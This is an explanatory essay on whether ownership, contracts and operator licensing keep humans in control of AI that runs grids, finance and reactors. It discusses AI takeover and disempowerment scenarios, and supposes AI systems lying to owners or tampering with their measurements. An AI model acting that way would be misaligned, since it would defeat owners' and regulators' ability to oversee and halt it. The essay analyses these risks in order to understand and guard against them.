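# Human ownership, licensing and legal authority over AI systems that run infrastructure

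## The claim that depending on AI does not mean being controlled by it

People own, license and regulate the power grids, banks and freight networks that modern societies depend on. Companies now give some of the daily work in those networks to artificial intelligence (AI), which has started a dispute about whether these legal powers keep humans in charge. One view is that they do, however heavily a service depends on AI, because AI systems own nothing and their owners can replace them. The other view is that legal powers give humans little control when nobody can use them without breaking the service, or when the people who hold them no longer understand what the AI systems are doing.

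Suppose an electric utility in the United States generates its own power and uses an AI system for dispatch, which means continuously deciding which power stations run and at what output. Shareholders own the utility, or in some places a city or a state does. The utility owns the stations and the wires, and typically rents the dispatch software from a vendor that owns the code. A certified operator is always on duty in the control room, and the operator or the operator's managers can take the software out of service if it goes wrong. The state utility commission can restrict its use, a court can grant an injunction, and the federal government has emergency powers over the grid. The AI system holds no rights, even though it may be doing work that no employee has done by hand for years.

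Four terms distinguish these positions. *Legal title* is ownership that courts recognise and will enforce, such as a utility's ownership of its power stations. *Formal authority* is the broader recognised right to decide, whether it comes from ownership, contract, a licence, an office or a statute. A control room operator, for example, has formal authority over dispatch but owns none of the equipment. *Effective control*, which economists call real authority, is the actual ability to make a system do something or stop doing it. *Operational dependence* is being unable to keep a service running without a particular system or supplier. An operator with formal authority to switch off the AI also has effective control if the grid can then be run by hand, but will hesitate to use that authority if switching off the AI would black out the city.

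### The worry and the legal reply

AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Their best-known fear is an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain power over society that humans cannot take back. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlines a scenario in which AI systems grow more powerful, develop goals incompatible with human survival, and acquire enough operational capacity to act on those goals, unnoticed or against resistance. MIRI's main focus is persuading humanity to stop building ever more powerful AI, though the essay gives its author's views and not those of the whole institute. Acquiring operational capacity looks hard for an AI that has to break into the power grid, but an AI that already dispatches the grid's electricity would not need to break in. The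 disputed view is that a misaligned AI needs less to take power once AI runs vital systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence step by step, even without hostile AI, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Each firm or ministry hands over a little more of its work because AI does it better, and the combined effect may be irreversible.

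The legal reply to both worries runs as follows.

1. AI systems have no legal standing. They cannot own property, hold a licence or bring a lawsuit.
2. Humans hold the title and the licences, directly or through companies and states.
3. Those rights include the right to replace an AI system or halt it.
4. Courts and police will enforce that right against anyone who obstructs it.
5. Dependence on an AI system therefore does not transfer control to it.

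Premise 1 fairly describes present law, but people disagree about how long it will hold and how much it matters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may come to own themselves in effect, and an AI could also act through a human who lets it use a bank account and signs documents for it. Defenders of the reply expect that no powerful society will grant AI systems strong property rights before it trusts their goals, and the economist Robin Hanson argues that humans should in any case rely more on shared law than on shared values. Both sides accept premises 2 and 3 for today's infrastructure. Premise 4 is less convincing to people who expect courts and police to depend on AI too.

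Most of the disagreement, though, is over the step to line 5. The four premises concern formal authority, but the conclusion must concern effective control to answer the worry. That step relies on the unstated assumption that the people with the right to halt a system will notice when they should exercise that right and will be willing to accept the consequences.

### Reasons to expect that owners will keep control

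The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have done the most to supply that assumption, although property law is not their main subject. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argues that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word is not meant to be dismissive. They expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to hold most of the control, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

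The most important part of Narayanan and Kapoor's (2025) account for the legal reply is where they locate the limits on AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and an effect on society. Someone has to turn a model into a product, someone has to adopt it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Harm arises when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so each link is a place to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A licensing rule is one such limit, because dispatch software does not gain a licence by forecasting more accurately.

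On safety they go further. Keeping control of AI systems that are not aligned is possible, they argue, and does not look especially hard.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, but point out that this includes uses like transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation with preventing widespread careless use. They also mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident drawbacks. These examples are good evidence that regulated professions delegate slowly, but weaker evidence for line 5, because they give little evidence of whether a hospital or control centre that had already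 delegated the work could take it back. The survey figures are also from 2024, which is a long time ago for this technology.

The two authors acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it automates AI research and so speeds up its own progress.

By late 2026 the position's emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They also call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan regular tests of progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote. They describe institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform, and criticise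 people who treat existing organisations, professions and rules as fixed. This supports the legal reply less than it first appears to, because the numbered argument relies on titles, licences and courts as they are.

The same essay calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For a utility, resilience could mean a second supplier, or a crew that can still run dispatch by hand. These measures directly reduce operational dependence, and legal title does not provide them.

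Critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis expect the owners of capital to remain human, to stay aware of what their AI systems bring about, and to be able to redirect that labour if they dislike the result. They expect the same of politicians. Both expectations depend on three conditions: AI systems are honest enough not to lie grossly or tamper with the measurements their owners rely on, nobody gives these systems strong property rights too early, and no world war makes every state abandon caution. Under those conditions, the critics argue, if an economy began to starve its citizens to build ever more machines, some candidate would win votes by promising to stop it.

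These critics' argument does not require owners to understand every operation. Shareholders today have only a vague idea of what their companies do day to day, yet the companies still work largely for the shareholders' benefit. The critics do expect power to concentrate in a few human hands. Taken literally, the legal reply implies that this outcome would be a success, since humans would still hold every legal title. The critics also concede that the honesty condition could fail, and that the feedback loops in the disempowerment story would then make it hard to restore.

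### Reasons to expect that they will not

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies and states serve human interests at all, a question the legal reply does not address. Part of the answer is deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy, but they argue that the larger part is implicit pressure. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. An economy that depends on human labour and spending has to keep people able to work and buy. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them represented, and would have much less reason if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits. If AI takes over the labour, the implicit pressure disappears. Deliberate action also becomes less effective, because a strike has little effect on an employer that can use machines instead.

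Their economic chapter distinguishes two outcomes. Under *absolute disempowerment*, humans struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Under *relative disempowerment*, humans may stay rich through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income, but their part in economic decisions shrinks and growth increasingly serves ends other than their own. The second outcome bears more directly on the legal reply, because every premise of that reply can be true while the owners hold legal title, receive dividends and control very little.

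Several pressures increase dependence on AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that let the AI decide. AI labour may also be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to supervise, even when they want to. And once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and workers stop investing in the human skill it requires, sometimes well before the machine can fully do the job. A utility that first used AI in its control room for convenience can come to depend on it when experienced dispatchers retire and nobody has trained successors. The utility still has the right to replace its AI system, but in practice it can only replace it with another AI system.

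This also bears on the critics' shareholder comparison. An owner who sees a company doing harm to stay competitive can stop that company, but its rivals will carry on, since the harm comes from the competition. The critics can answer that regulation exists for such cases. The two camps still disagree about whether an owner needs to understand how the AI works or only what it delivers. If results are enough, the argument depends almost entirely on measuring them honestly, and the critics doubt that this can be relied on.

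The disempowerment argument also has a weakness. Because no economy has ever stopped relying on human labour, Kulveit and colleagues have to reason from incentives instead of an actual case. They acknowledge that the implicit pressure this reliance creates is hard to recognise because nobody has seen an economy without it.

MIRI's essay focuses on the decision to shut AI down. It accepts that servers and power grids can be switched off, but argues that optimists confuse what could happen with what they should expect, as a bank would if it relied on hackers choosing not to attack. It argues that because AI brings real gains, organisations connect the best available system to whatever will benefit. In the essay's toy example, two investment firms use equally good AI traders. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting, while the other follows them blindly and makes far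 more money once the AI reliably beats human traders. Each gain then becomes the baseline. A hospital that uses AI to go from saving one hundred lives a week to two hundred cannot remove it without, in effect, killing a hundred patients a week. Switching off therefore means a greater loss with each generation of systems, while experts continue to disagree about whether there is any danger.

The essay's historical example is from 1931, when the US government considered cutting electric power across the country for two minutes in tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected to the cost and the risk to life, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay also cites deaths from real outages, including as many as 90 in the north-eastern blackout of 2003 and about 700 when the Texas grid failed in 2021.

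The Edison story proves little about emergencies, since the only benefit at stake was symbolic. The Texas case is partly evidence against the essay's argument, because the state's grid operator itself ordered large blackouts to save the rest of the grid from collapse. Officials do impose terrible harm when the alternative is clearly worse and minutes away. The essay is more convincing about slow threats that experts dispute, where the official who gives the order must justify certain deaths against a contested risk. It also treats halting an AI system and halting the service it supports as one decision, though infrastructure managers can sometimes separate them. How far they can do so depends on what the utility has kept in reserve.

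### How much AI runs already

Both sides' predictions depend on how much AI does today, so it matters whether software advises an operator or acts on equipment directly. In electric power, most of the reported uses are advisory. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles from a trade publication, reports that utilities use deep learning to forecast load and weather and to manage the vegetation around power lines, for which the New York Power Authority analyses drone footage. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to help find room on the network for large new customers. In each of these uses, a person can still decide whether to act on the output. The collection also lists demand response, in which customers cut their consumption when the grid is short of power, and the pooling of small sources such as home batteries. These programmes are closer to direct control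 because they often send signals straight to customers' equipment.

AI can go from giving advice to exercising control without any change of ownership. The MIRI essay mentions that Google used DeepMind's AI in 2016 to cut the energy for cooling its servers by 40%. That system recommended settings, and staff applied them. In 2018 Google, which still owned the buildings, let a successor system adjust the cooling equipment directly, while staff supervised and could take back control.

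Finance and logistics already delegate some decisions more directly. A trading algorithm that submits its own orders acts before any person reviews the trade, and routing software may assign shipments in the same way. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues named trading and logistics among the fields where people have handed choices to algorithms. They described the total as small, without giving a figure, and said individual humans still guided most economic activity.

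Regulators have begun to ask for information on AI use, at least in the power sector. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which oversees the state's utilities, opened an inquiry that Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, described as an audit. The order requires electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, by mid-November, and to disclose their policies for managing AI. The commission will then judge those policies against accepted AI governance frameworks. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities will then report twice a year and must state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists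 facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses.

The commission's stated concerns include hallucinations (confident but false outputs), configuration errors, cyberattacks and brittleness, along with their consequences for safety and reliability, but not a hostile AI. The order offers evidence for both sides of the larger dispute. The commission noticed a growing dependence on AI and used its existing powers to investigate, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to do. But although it already had formal authority over these utilities, it had to order an inventory to find out what they were running.

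The utilities may have trouble answering. An expert quoted in Utility Dive's *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026), a newsletter from October, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A utility in that position owns the system but has a poor basis for deciding when to halt it. The newsletter also reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider deployment, so for now the difficulty is also slowing the handover. The New York order may not show how far the handover has gone, because its definition of an AI system covers predictions, recommendations and decisions. Whether the inventories separate advice from direct control will depend on how each utility describes its uses.

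## How ownership and contracts give control, and where they stop

Legal title gives an owner the right to decide what an asset does, or sometimes only part of that right. To change a faulty system, the owner also needs someone to notice the fault and someone with the passwords, tools and skill to carry out the decision. The owner needs a substitute as well, because otherwise stopping the system stops the service.

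Suppose a utility's rented dispatch software starts to favour expensive power stations. An engineer has to notice this, which is hard if nobody independently works out what a good schedule would look like. The managers can then order the software out of service, but if it runs on the vendor's servers, only the vendor can correct it.

In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) draws a similar distinction for regions and countries. *Legal sovereignty* concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, including intellectual property. *Operational sovereignty* is the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, check those decisions and act on them within physical limits. A country may own an AI model outright but lack the electricity or network links to run it. Cruzes, a network engineer at the equipment maker Ciena who writes in a personal capacity, wants AI agents to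 help coordinate data centres, networks and power. These agents could give an operator a better view of its infrastructure, but they would also add another system that the operator may be unable to replace.

### What an owner may decide

No contract can cover everything that might happen to a power station over forty years. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), built a theory of ownership around such gaps in contracts. In their theory, the owner of an asset holds the *residual control rights*, the right to decide whatever contract and law leave open. If a utility hires a company to run its power station and the contract does not cover a new type of fuel, the utility decides whether to burn it. Ownership also gives the utility bargaining power, because it can withhold the station from people who need it for their work.

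These rights attach to a particular asset, and a modern machine often consists of several assets. The buyer of a train usually owns the vehicle but has only a licence to use its software. The software's owner keeps the residual rights in the code, subject to the exceptions in copyright law. Either owner can then block a change that needs the consent of both. A utility that uses dispatch software over the internet is in an even weaker position because it has no copy of the software.

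Owners can reduce this problem by negotiating contract terms in advance. A termination clause lets the owner end the contract if the supplier breaks it, or after giving notice, but it doesn't provide a replacement supplier. A *step-in right* lets the owner temporarily take over the work when the supplier fails, with access to the supplier's systems and premises, but the owner needs people who can do it.

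Under *source-code escrow*, a third party keeps a copy of the software's code and releases it to the owner if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. To run an AI system, the owner would also need the trained model, its settings and sufficiently powerful computers. A vendor that builds its product on another company's model may have no right to deposit that model in escrow, and often has no copy of it.

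An exit plan describes how the service would move to another supplier or back in-house. It covers things like data formats, how long the old and new systems run side by side, and what help the departing supplier must give. Bank regulators already expect such plans for important outsourced services. Owners can find out whether a plan works only by rehearsing it, but they are tempted to skip the rehearsal because it costs money and may disturb the service.

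None of these terms helps an owner notice that something is wrong. Rights to audit the supplier and inspect its logs can, but only if someone spends time using them.

### Why owners approve what they have not checked

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled how much time an owner will choose to spend investigating projects. An owner and an agent, such as a manager, face several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates them. Some would do serious harm, so neither party wants to pick at random. The owner's best project is worth B to the owner. The agent may prefer a different one, which is worth a fraction *a* of B to the owner on average. The fraction *a* measures congruence, their term for how well the two parties' interests match.

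The owner becomes fully informed with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent becomes informed with probability *e*. An informed owner chooses the best project, whatever the agent recommends. An uninformed owner approves the proposal of an informed agent, because it is worth something on average and the owner has nothing better to suggest. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Investigating costs the owner g(E), so the owner's expected payoff is

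E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B − g(E).

This example sets B = 1 and the monitoring cost at E²/2. The marginal benefit of monitoring is then 1 − ae and its marginal cost is E, so the owner does best by setting E = 1 − ae. The agent decides whenever it is informed and the owner is not, which happens in a share (1 − E)e of cases. The results below use e = 0.95.

| | a = 0.3 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is informed and decides | 71.5% | 14.5% |
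| Agent decides | 27.1% | 81.2% |
| Neither is informed, nothing happens | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Owner's payoff after monitoring costs | 0.54 | 0.87 |

The owner has the same title and right to overrule in both columns. Effective control passes to the agent in the second column because checking a reliable agent is rarely worth the effort, and this leaves the owner better off. A more capable agent also gains more effective control. At a = 0.9, an agent that was informed only half the time would decide about 23% of cases instead of 81%.

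This supports both sides of the larger dispute. A capable and usually reliable AI system can end up making most of the decisions even though nobody has given it new rights. But an informed owner can still overrule any of its decisions, and in the model the system has no way to resist.

The model also assumes that the owner knows how reliable the agent is. Suppose the owner believes that *a* is 0.9 when it is really 0.3. The owner then investigates about one case in seven and gets a payoff of 0.38, while an owner who knew the true value would get 0.54. Checking so rarely also leaves the owner few chances to discover the mistake. Moreover, *a* is an average, so a value of 0.9 could describe a system whose choices are always slightly worse than the owner's best, or one that is perfect nine times in ten and useless the tenth time. If the tenth case could be a regional blackout, the owner should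 monitor much more than the formula implies.

In the full model, the agent's effort also depends on the owner's. A manager who expects to be overruled investigates less, so an owner who monitors very closely loses some of the manager's initiative. The worked example holds *e* fixed, which probably describes software better, since software does not work less thoroughly when someone double-checks its forecasts.

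Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift decisions towards the agent while the owner keeps formal authority. One is overload, when the owner has too many activities to follow. Another is urgency, when the owner has time for only a cursory check. Both are common in control rooms. They also consider an owner who lets the agent act first and can stop it afterwards, but loses something by doing so. Such an owner intervenes only when the gain exceeds the loss. Operational dependence increases that loss, so a dependent owner will tolerate worse decisions before using the right to stop the agent.

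### The Newag trains

Train operators in Poland found that an owner can know about a fault and have every right to fix it, yet be unable to. The case involves ordinary software, not AI. Lower Silesian Railways, a regional company, uses 11 Impuls trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag, according to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), maintained them, and in 2022 trains it had serviced would not start.

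RAILTARGET reported that more than half of the trains were soon out of service and that the railway had to change its timetable. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system" that appeared nowhere in 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS, which faced contractual penalties of several thousand złoty a day, hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector.

After two months of analysis, the researchers concluded that someone had deliberately written locks into the trains' software. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes how the locks worked. An early version disabled a train that had stood still for ten days. Newag later repaired two locked trains without disclosing what it had fixed, and the researchers found that the limit on those trains had risen to 21 days. The newer software also checked whether a train was near a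 known workshop. One batch of trains shut down when passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, stranding passengers.

Woźniak explains in *Newag admits* that another train locked itself on fixed dates in November and December. The November date matched maintenance that an independent yard had scheduled for 2021. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. Newag denies writing any locks and blames unauthorised interference for the faults (Newag, 2025).

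The researchers unlocked most of the trains without changing the program. The onboard controllers keep the program and its settings in separate types of memory, and changing certain stored values was enough. Changing the program would have meant certifying it again before the trains could legally run on public tracks, so the researchers did not fix the train that had the date lock. Another operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, disconnected the GPS receiver. In each case the owner's title was never in doubt, and finding out how the lock worked restored control. The certification rule exists for safety, but it made it harder for the owners to remove code they did not want.

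In response, Newag demanded that operators withdraw the repaired trains, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*. It then sued SPS and the three researchers. It is seeking 6.453 million złoty (about $1.7 million) in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and 5.1 million złoty in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. The Warsaw trial opened on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold it in private. Neither court had ruled when iFixit described the two cases.

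Part of the Warsaw case depends on a decision of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag once hinted that the researchers had put the locks there themselves, but it now states in its lawsuit that they installed no modified software. It argues that they therefore corrected no errors and had no right to decompile anything. If the court agrees, an owner might need the maker's permission to find out why its train will not start, at least when the fix is a change of settings. Woźniak objects that nobody can know what to adjust without first understanding how the system works.

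Better contracts could have prevented much of this. The price of a train normally includes a licence to use the software. Newag (2026) reports in its annual accounts that customers draft most of the contract terms and that it has little influence on anything except the price. Buyers were therefore well placed to demand source code, full documentation and permission for third parties to modify the software. Woźniak recommends demanding all three for every publicly funded system.

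Customers have kept buying Newag trains despite the affair. In January 2026 the region of Lesser Poland ordered seven more Impuls trains, according to Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026). The national long-distance carrier has ordered 35 other Newag trains and ten years of maintenance, as PAP's *Newag inks PLN 2.7 bln contract with PKP Intercity* reports. However, Lesser Poland's operator has kept some choice over who overhauls its trains. In December 2025 it put the overhaul of its existing Impuls trains out to open tender, according to KIO, Poland's appeals chamber for public procurement.

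### A checklist for owners

Arthur Sidney's Institutional Authority Test, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), treats human control as something an institution has to maintain. A responsible person or body must receive the relevant information, have authority over the specific function and have the technical means to intervene, and must keep these abilities as systems and vendors change. The table presents the test's six headings as questions for an owner, with answers for the Polish trains.

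| Heading | Question for the owner | The Polish trains |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who has the right to decide? | Operators owned the trains, and Newag the software |
| Intervention authority | Who can stop or change the system? | Operators could stop a train but could not restart a locked one |
| Accountability | Who answers for failures? | SPS faced daily penalties, and Newag denied responsibility |
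| Runtime governance | Who can explain what the system is doing as it runs? | Neither the operators nor SPS, until the researchers had analysed the code |
| Coordination | Do owner, supplier and maintainer share what they know? | Newag did not disclose how it had unlocked trains |
| Public legitimacy | Can the public examine what happened? | A parliamentary committee held meetings, and the Warsaw trial is open |

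The operators had a clear answer only to the first question, and even there they shared authority with the manufacturer. Sidney allows several bodies to share power, as long as there is a traceable path from evidence to a decision and from the decision to enforceable action.

Sidney also describes "authority drift", in which practical power passes gradually to AI systems or outside providers without anyone deciding to give it up. Under Aghion and Tirole's formula, this could happen without carelessness, since each improvement in the system makes it reasonable to check a little less. An owner who answers the six questions only when buying the system would miss this drift, so it makes more sense to ask them again after every major update or change of supplier.

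### Whether shareholders would stay in charge

Critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis expect human owners of capital to stay in charge. This view faces two objections, one about wealth and the other about control.

The objection about wealth is that growth will dilute existing owners' shares. Rapid growth creates most of its new value in new kinds of assets, and investors cannot buy a stake in all of them. Even now, no fund owns a share of every start-up. If newcomers capture 1% of the total in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after about 69 rounds, or after about seven if newcomers capture 10%. The original owners may still become much richer in absolute terms, but they matter less. Landed aristocracies lost influence to industrialists in a similar way.

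Those industrialists were human, though. Dilution takes power from humanity as a whole only if AI systems can keep what they earn, and current law does not allow that.

The objection about control applies even if AI systems own nothing and humans hold all the shares. Investors know far less about a company than its managers do, and most spread their money too widely to study any one firm. They can mostly only prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would act faster, in industries that investors understand even less, which would lead to the relative disempowerment of humans.

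As Aghion and Tirole point out, shareholders have formal authority over only a few matters, such as mergers, charter changes and the election of directors. But electing directors gives them indirect power over everything else. They can replace a board through a takeover or a proxy fight, which is a contest for shareholders' votes. To do this well, they need honest information about results and someone better to appoint. Finding someone better may become difficult if every available management team relies on the same few AI models.

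If AI managers reliably wanted what their owners want, losing control in this sense would do little harm. In the worked example, at a = 1, the agent would decide roughly 90% of cases, and the owner would lose nothing by approving its decisions.

The number of owners also matters. When two equal partners share a project, each does all the work of their own investigation but receives only half of the benefit. In the worked example with a = 0.3, the chance that at least one owner is informed falls from 71.5% with a single owner to about 46% with two, and the agent's share of decisions rises from 27% to about 52%. Large shareholders therefore have more reason than small ones to watch managers.

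*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing the income from a highly automated economy by how much control they give citizens. Under a basic income, citizens have only their political votes. A state investment fund can also govern companies as a shareholder, wherever those companies operate, and giving shares directly to citizens lets them vote as shareholders without going through the state. Under the option that gives citizens the most control, each would own some equipment fitted with a device that lets them direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and that doing it badly would carry immense risks. It is the only option on their list that gives owners the technical means to intervene. A shareholder vote, by contrast, changes how a power station runs only if directors, managers and then control-room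 staff act on it.

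## Licensed human operators in reactors, cockpits and grid control rooms

In several industries, the people who carry out an owner's decisions hold legal authority of their own. A *licensed operator* is someone a regulator has authorised to run a plant, aircraft or control room. Licensing also restricts owners, so even a utility that owns a nuclear reactor outright may not let its chief executive operate the controls without a licence.

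Licensing can act as a check on automation because the law requires a qualified person to be present, reserves certain acts or posts for that person, and lets them depart from normal rules in an emergency. Operators who misuse these powers can lose their licence and therefore their occupation. The table compares the US rules for existing reactors, airliners and the high-voltage grid.

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots | Grid operators |
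|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be present | For one running reactor, two senior operators and two operators on each shift | Two pilots, one of them in command | A certified person in each real-time post that affects reliability |
| What only they may do | Move the controls that directly change reactor power | Fly the aircraft, with the pilot in command as final authority | Fill those posts and issue operating instructions from them |
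| What they may override | Licence conditions, in an emergency, if a senior operator approves | Flight rules, as far as an emergency requires | Power companies' own plans, including by cutting off customers |
| What they can lose | Their licence | Their pilot certificate | Their certificate, while the employer risks large fines |

### How the three regimes work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators individually under Part 55 of its regulations. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, and use the controls to change the reactor's power at least five times. The licence expires after six years, and operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter to keep it active.

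These rules can more easily ensure that operators are present than that they are paying attention. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

Section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can take that authority away quickly. In October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while using their laptops, and the FAA revoked their certificates within a week.

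The threat of losing a certificate does not deter everyone. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain still had formal authority over the flight, but the co-pilot controlled the plane because he could keep the door locked.

Grid operators hold certificates from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body that writes and enforces reliability standards under federal oversight. Its standard PER-003 requires companies to fill key control-room posts with certified people. These operators can issue an *operating instruction*, a command to change or preserve the state of some part of the grid. The company that receives it must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal limits. Grid operators can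 therefore direct power stations that neither they nor their employers own, without waiting for a government emergency order.

NERC's rule, PER-003, requires a human to fill a particular post, whereas the reactor rules require a human to perform a particular act. Software already sends adjustments to power stations every few seconds to balance supply and demand, and PER-003 does not prevent AI from doing more of this work while a certified person sits in the room.

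### Reactors that do not need their operators

The NRC has loosened the rules for reactors as well. Part 53, a new set of regulations for licensing nuclear plants, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that Part 53 is optional, so developers can still apply under the older rules.

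Part 53 creates a class of plant called a *self-reliant-mitigation facility*, which can get through an accident without human help. The eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists the five criteria. The plant must meet its safety limits and pass its risk assessment without relying on anyone to act. No function required for safety may depend on human action. The plant's protective features must keep working despite any credible human error and must not need manual operation when equipment fails. Human action must not be important to defence in depth, the practice of providing several layers of protection in case one fails.

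*Generally licensed reactor operators* run these plants. The eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators* itself grants a licence to anyone who works in a post that may involve the controls and observes its conditions. The licence lapses when the person leaves the post.

In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) says that generally licensed operators need not apply to it for a licence or meet its medical requirements. Their employer trains and examines them under NRC-approved programmes and reports their names once a year. The NRC can still suspend an individual's licence. The NRC estimated the savings at about $2 million per facility. One commenter wanted them to keep licences and medical checks like those of other operators, but the NRC replied that generally licensed operators have minimal effect on safety.

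Part 53 does not remove people altogether. The main requirements are in the eCFR's *§ 53.730 Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel* and the eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*. At a self-reliant plant:

- Operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working.
- They must receive live data about the reactor, and be able to send out staff and carry out the emergency plan.
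- The company must have enough of them to monitor fuelled reactors continually, with someone responsible at all times.
- Only they may manipulate the controls, and one of them must directly supervise most changes to the reactor core.
- One of them must approve any emergency action that departs from the plant's licence.

The last power is striking, since the safety case assumes that nobody will need to do anything.

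The shutdown requirement applies to every Part 53 plant, partly because of a public comment. The draft required it only at self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at other plants might work off site, and that a design could leave them with no way to shut the reactor down immediately. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement.

The final text allows for remote operation because it does not say where operators must be, and the NRC expects that some self-reliant plants will not have staff on site around the clock. One person may also hold a licence for several reactors in different places if the same company runs them all. A company could therefore propose a single control centre for a scattered fleet, although the NRC would have to approve its staffing plan. The operators' effective control would then depend on a communications link and accurate data from the plant.

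The NRC has been less clear about whether software can take the operator's place in the safety case. A commenter asked it to list "digital software/controls" among the ways to protect a plant against human error. The NRC refused because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features of the design. In another reply, however, it let applicants decide whether to meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or some other method. Bad commands from a misaligned AI system cannot stop a reactor from cooling itself by natural circulation. But if the cooling depends on software, the plant relies on that software as it would otherwise rely on an operator.

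Part 53 also permits *load following*, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the older rules do not allow this. The plant must be able to immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safety, but under the eCFR text an automated control system alone can do this. AI dispatch software could therefore raise or lower a reactor's output without a person approving each change. Operators would still monitor the plant and could shut it down, but a shutdown is a crude response to a dispatch decision that is only expensive or suspicious.

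Existing plants keep their fixed minimum crews under section 50.54(m) of the older rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader overhaul of reactor licensing, including 40-year licence renewals. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarises 17 key provisions, none of which concerns control-room staffing. Separately, NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a slide presentation from February, lists a planned revision of Part 55, which mainly governs how people qualify for a licence. That revision may affect operators, but it need not reduce the number of people on shift.

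### Why regulators still want two pilots

Aircraft manufacturers and some airlines have been interested in smaller cockpit crews. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly the aircraft during the cruise while the other rested. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that, with current cockpit designs, there was not enough evidence to show that extended minimum-crew flights, in which one pilot rests while the other flies alone, would be as safe as today's two-pilot flights. The pilot flying alone might become ill or fall asleep, and nobody would cross-check that pilot's actions while the other rested. The resting pilot might also be groggy when woken to help. Most of these objections are stronger for flights with only one pilot on board.

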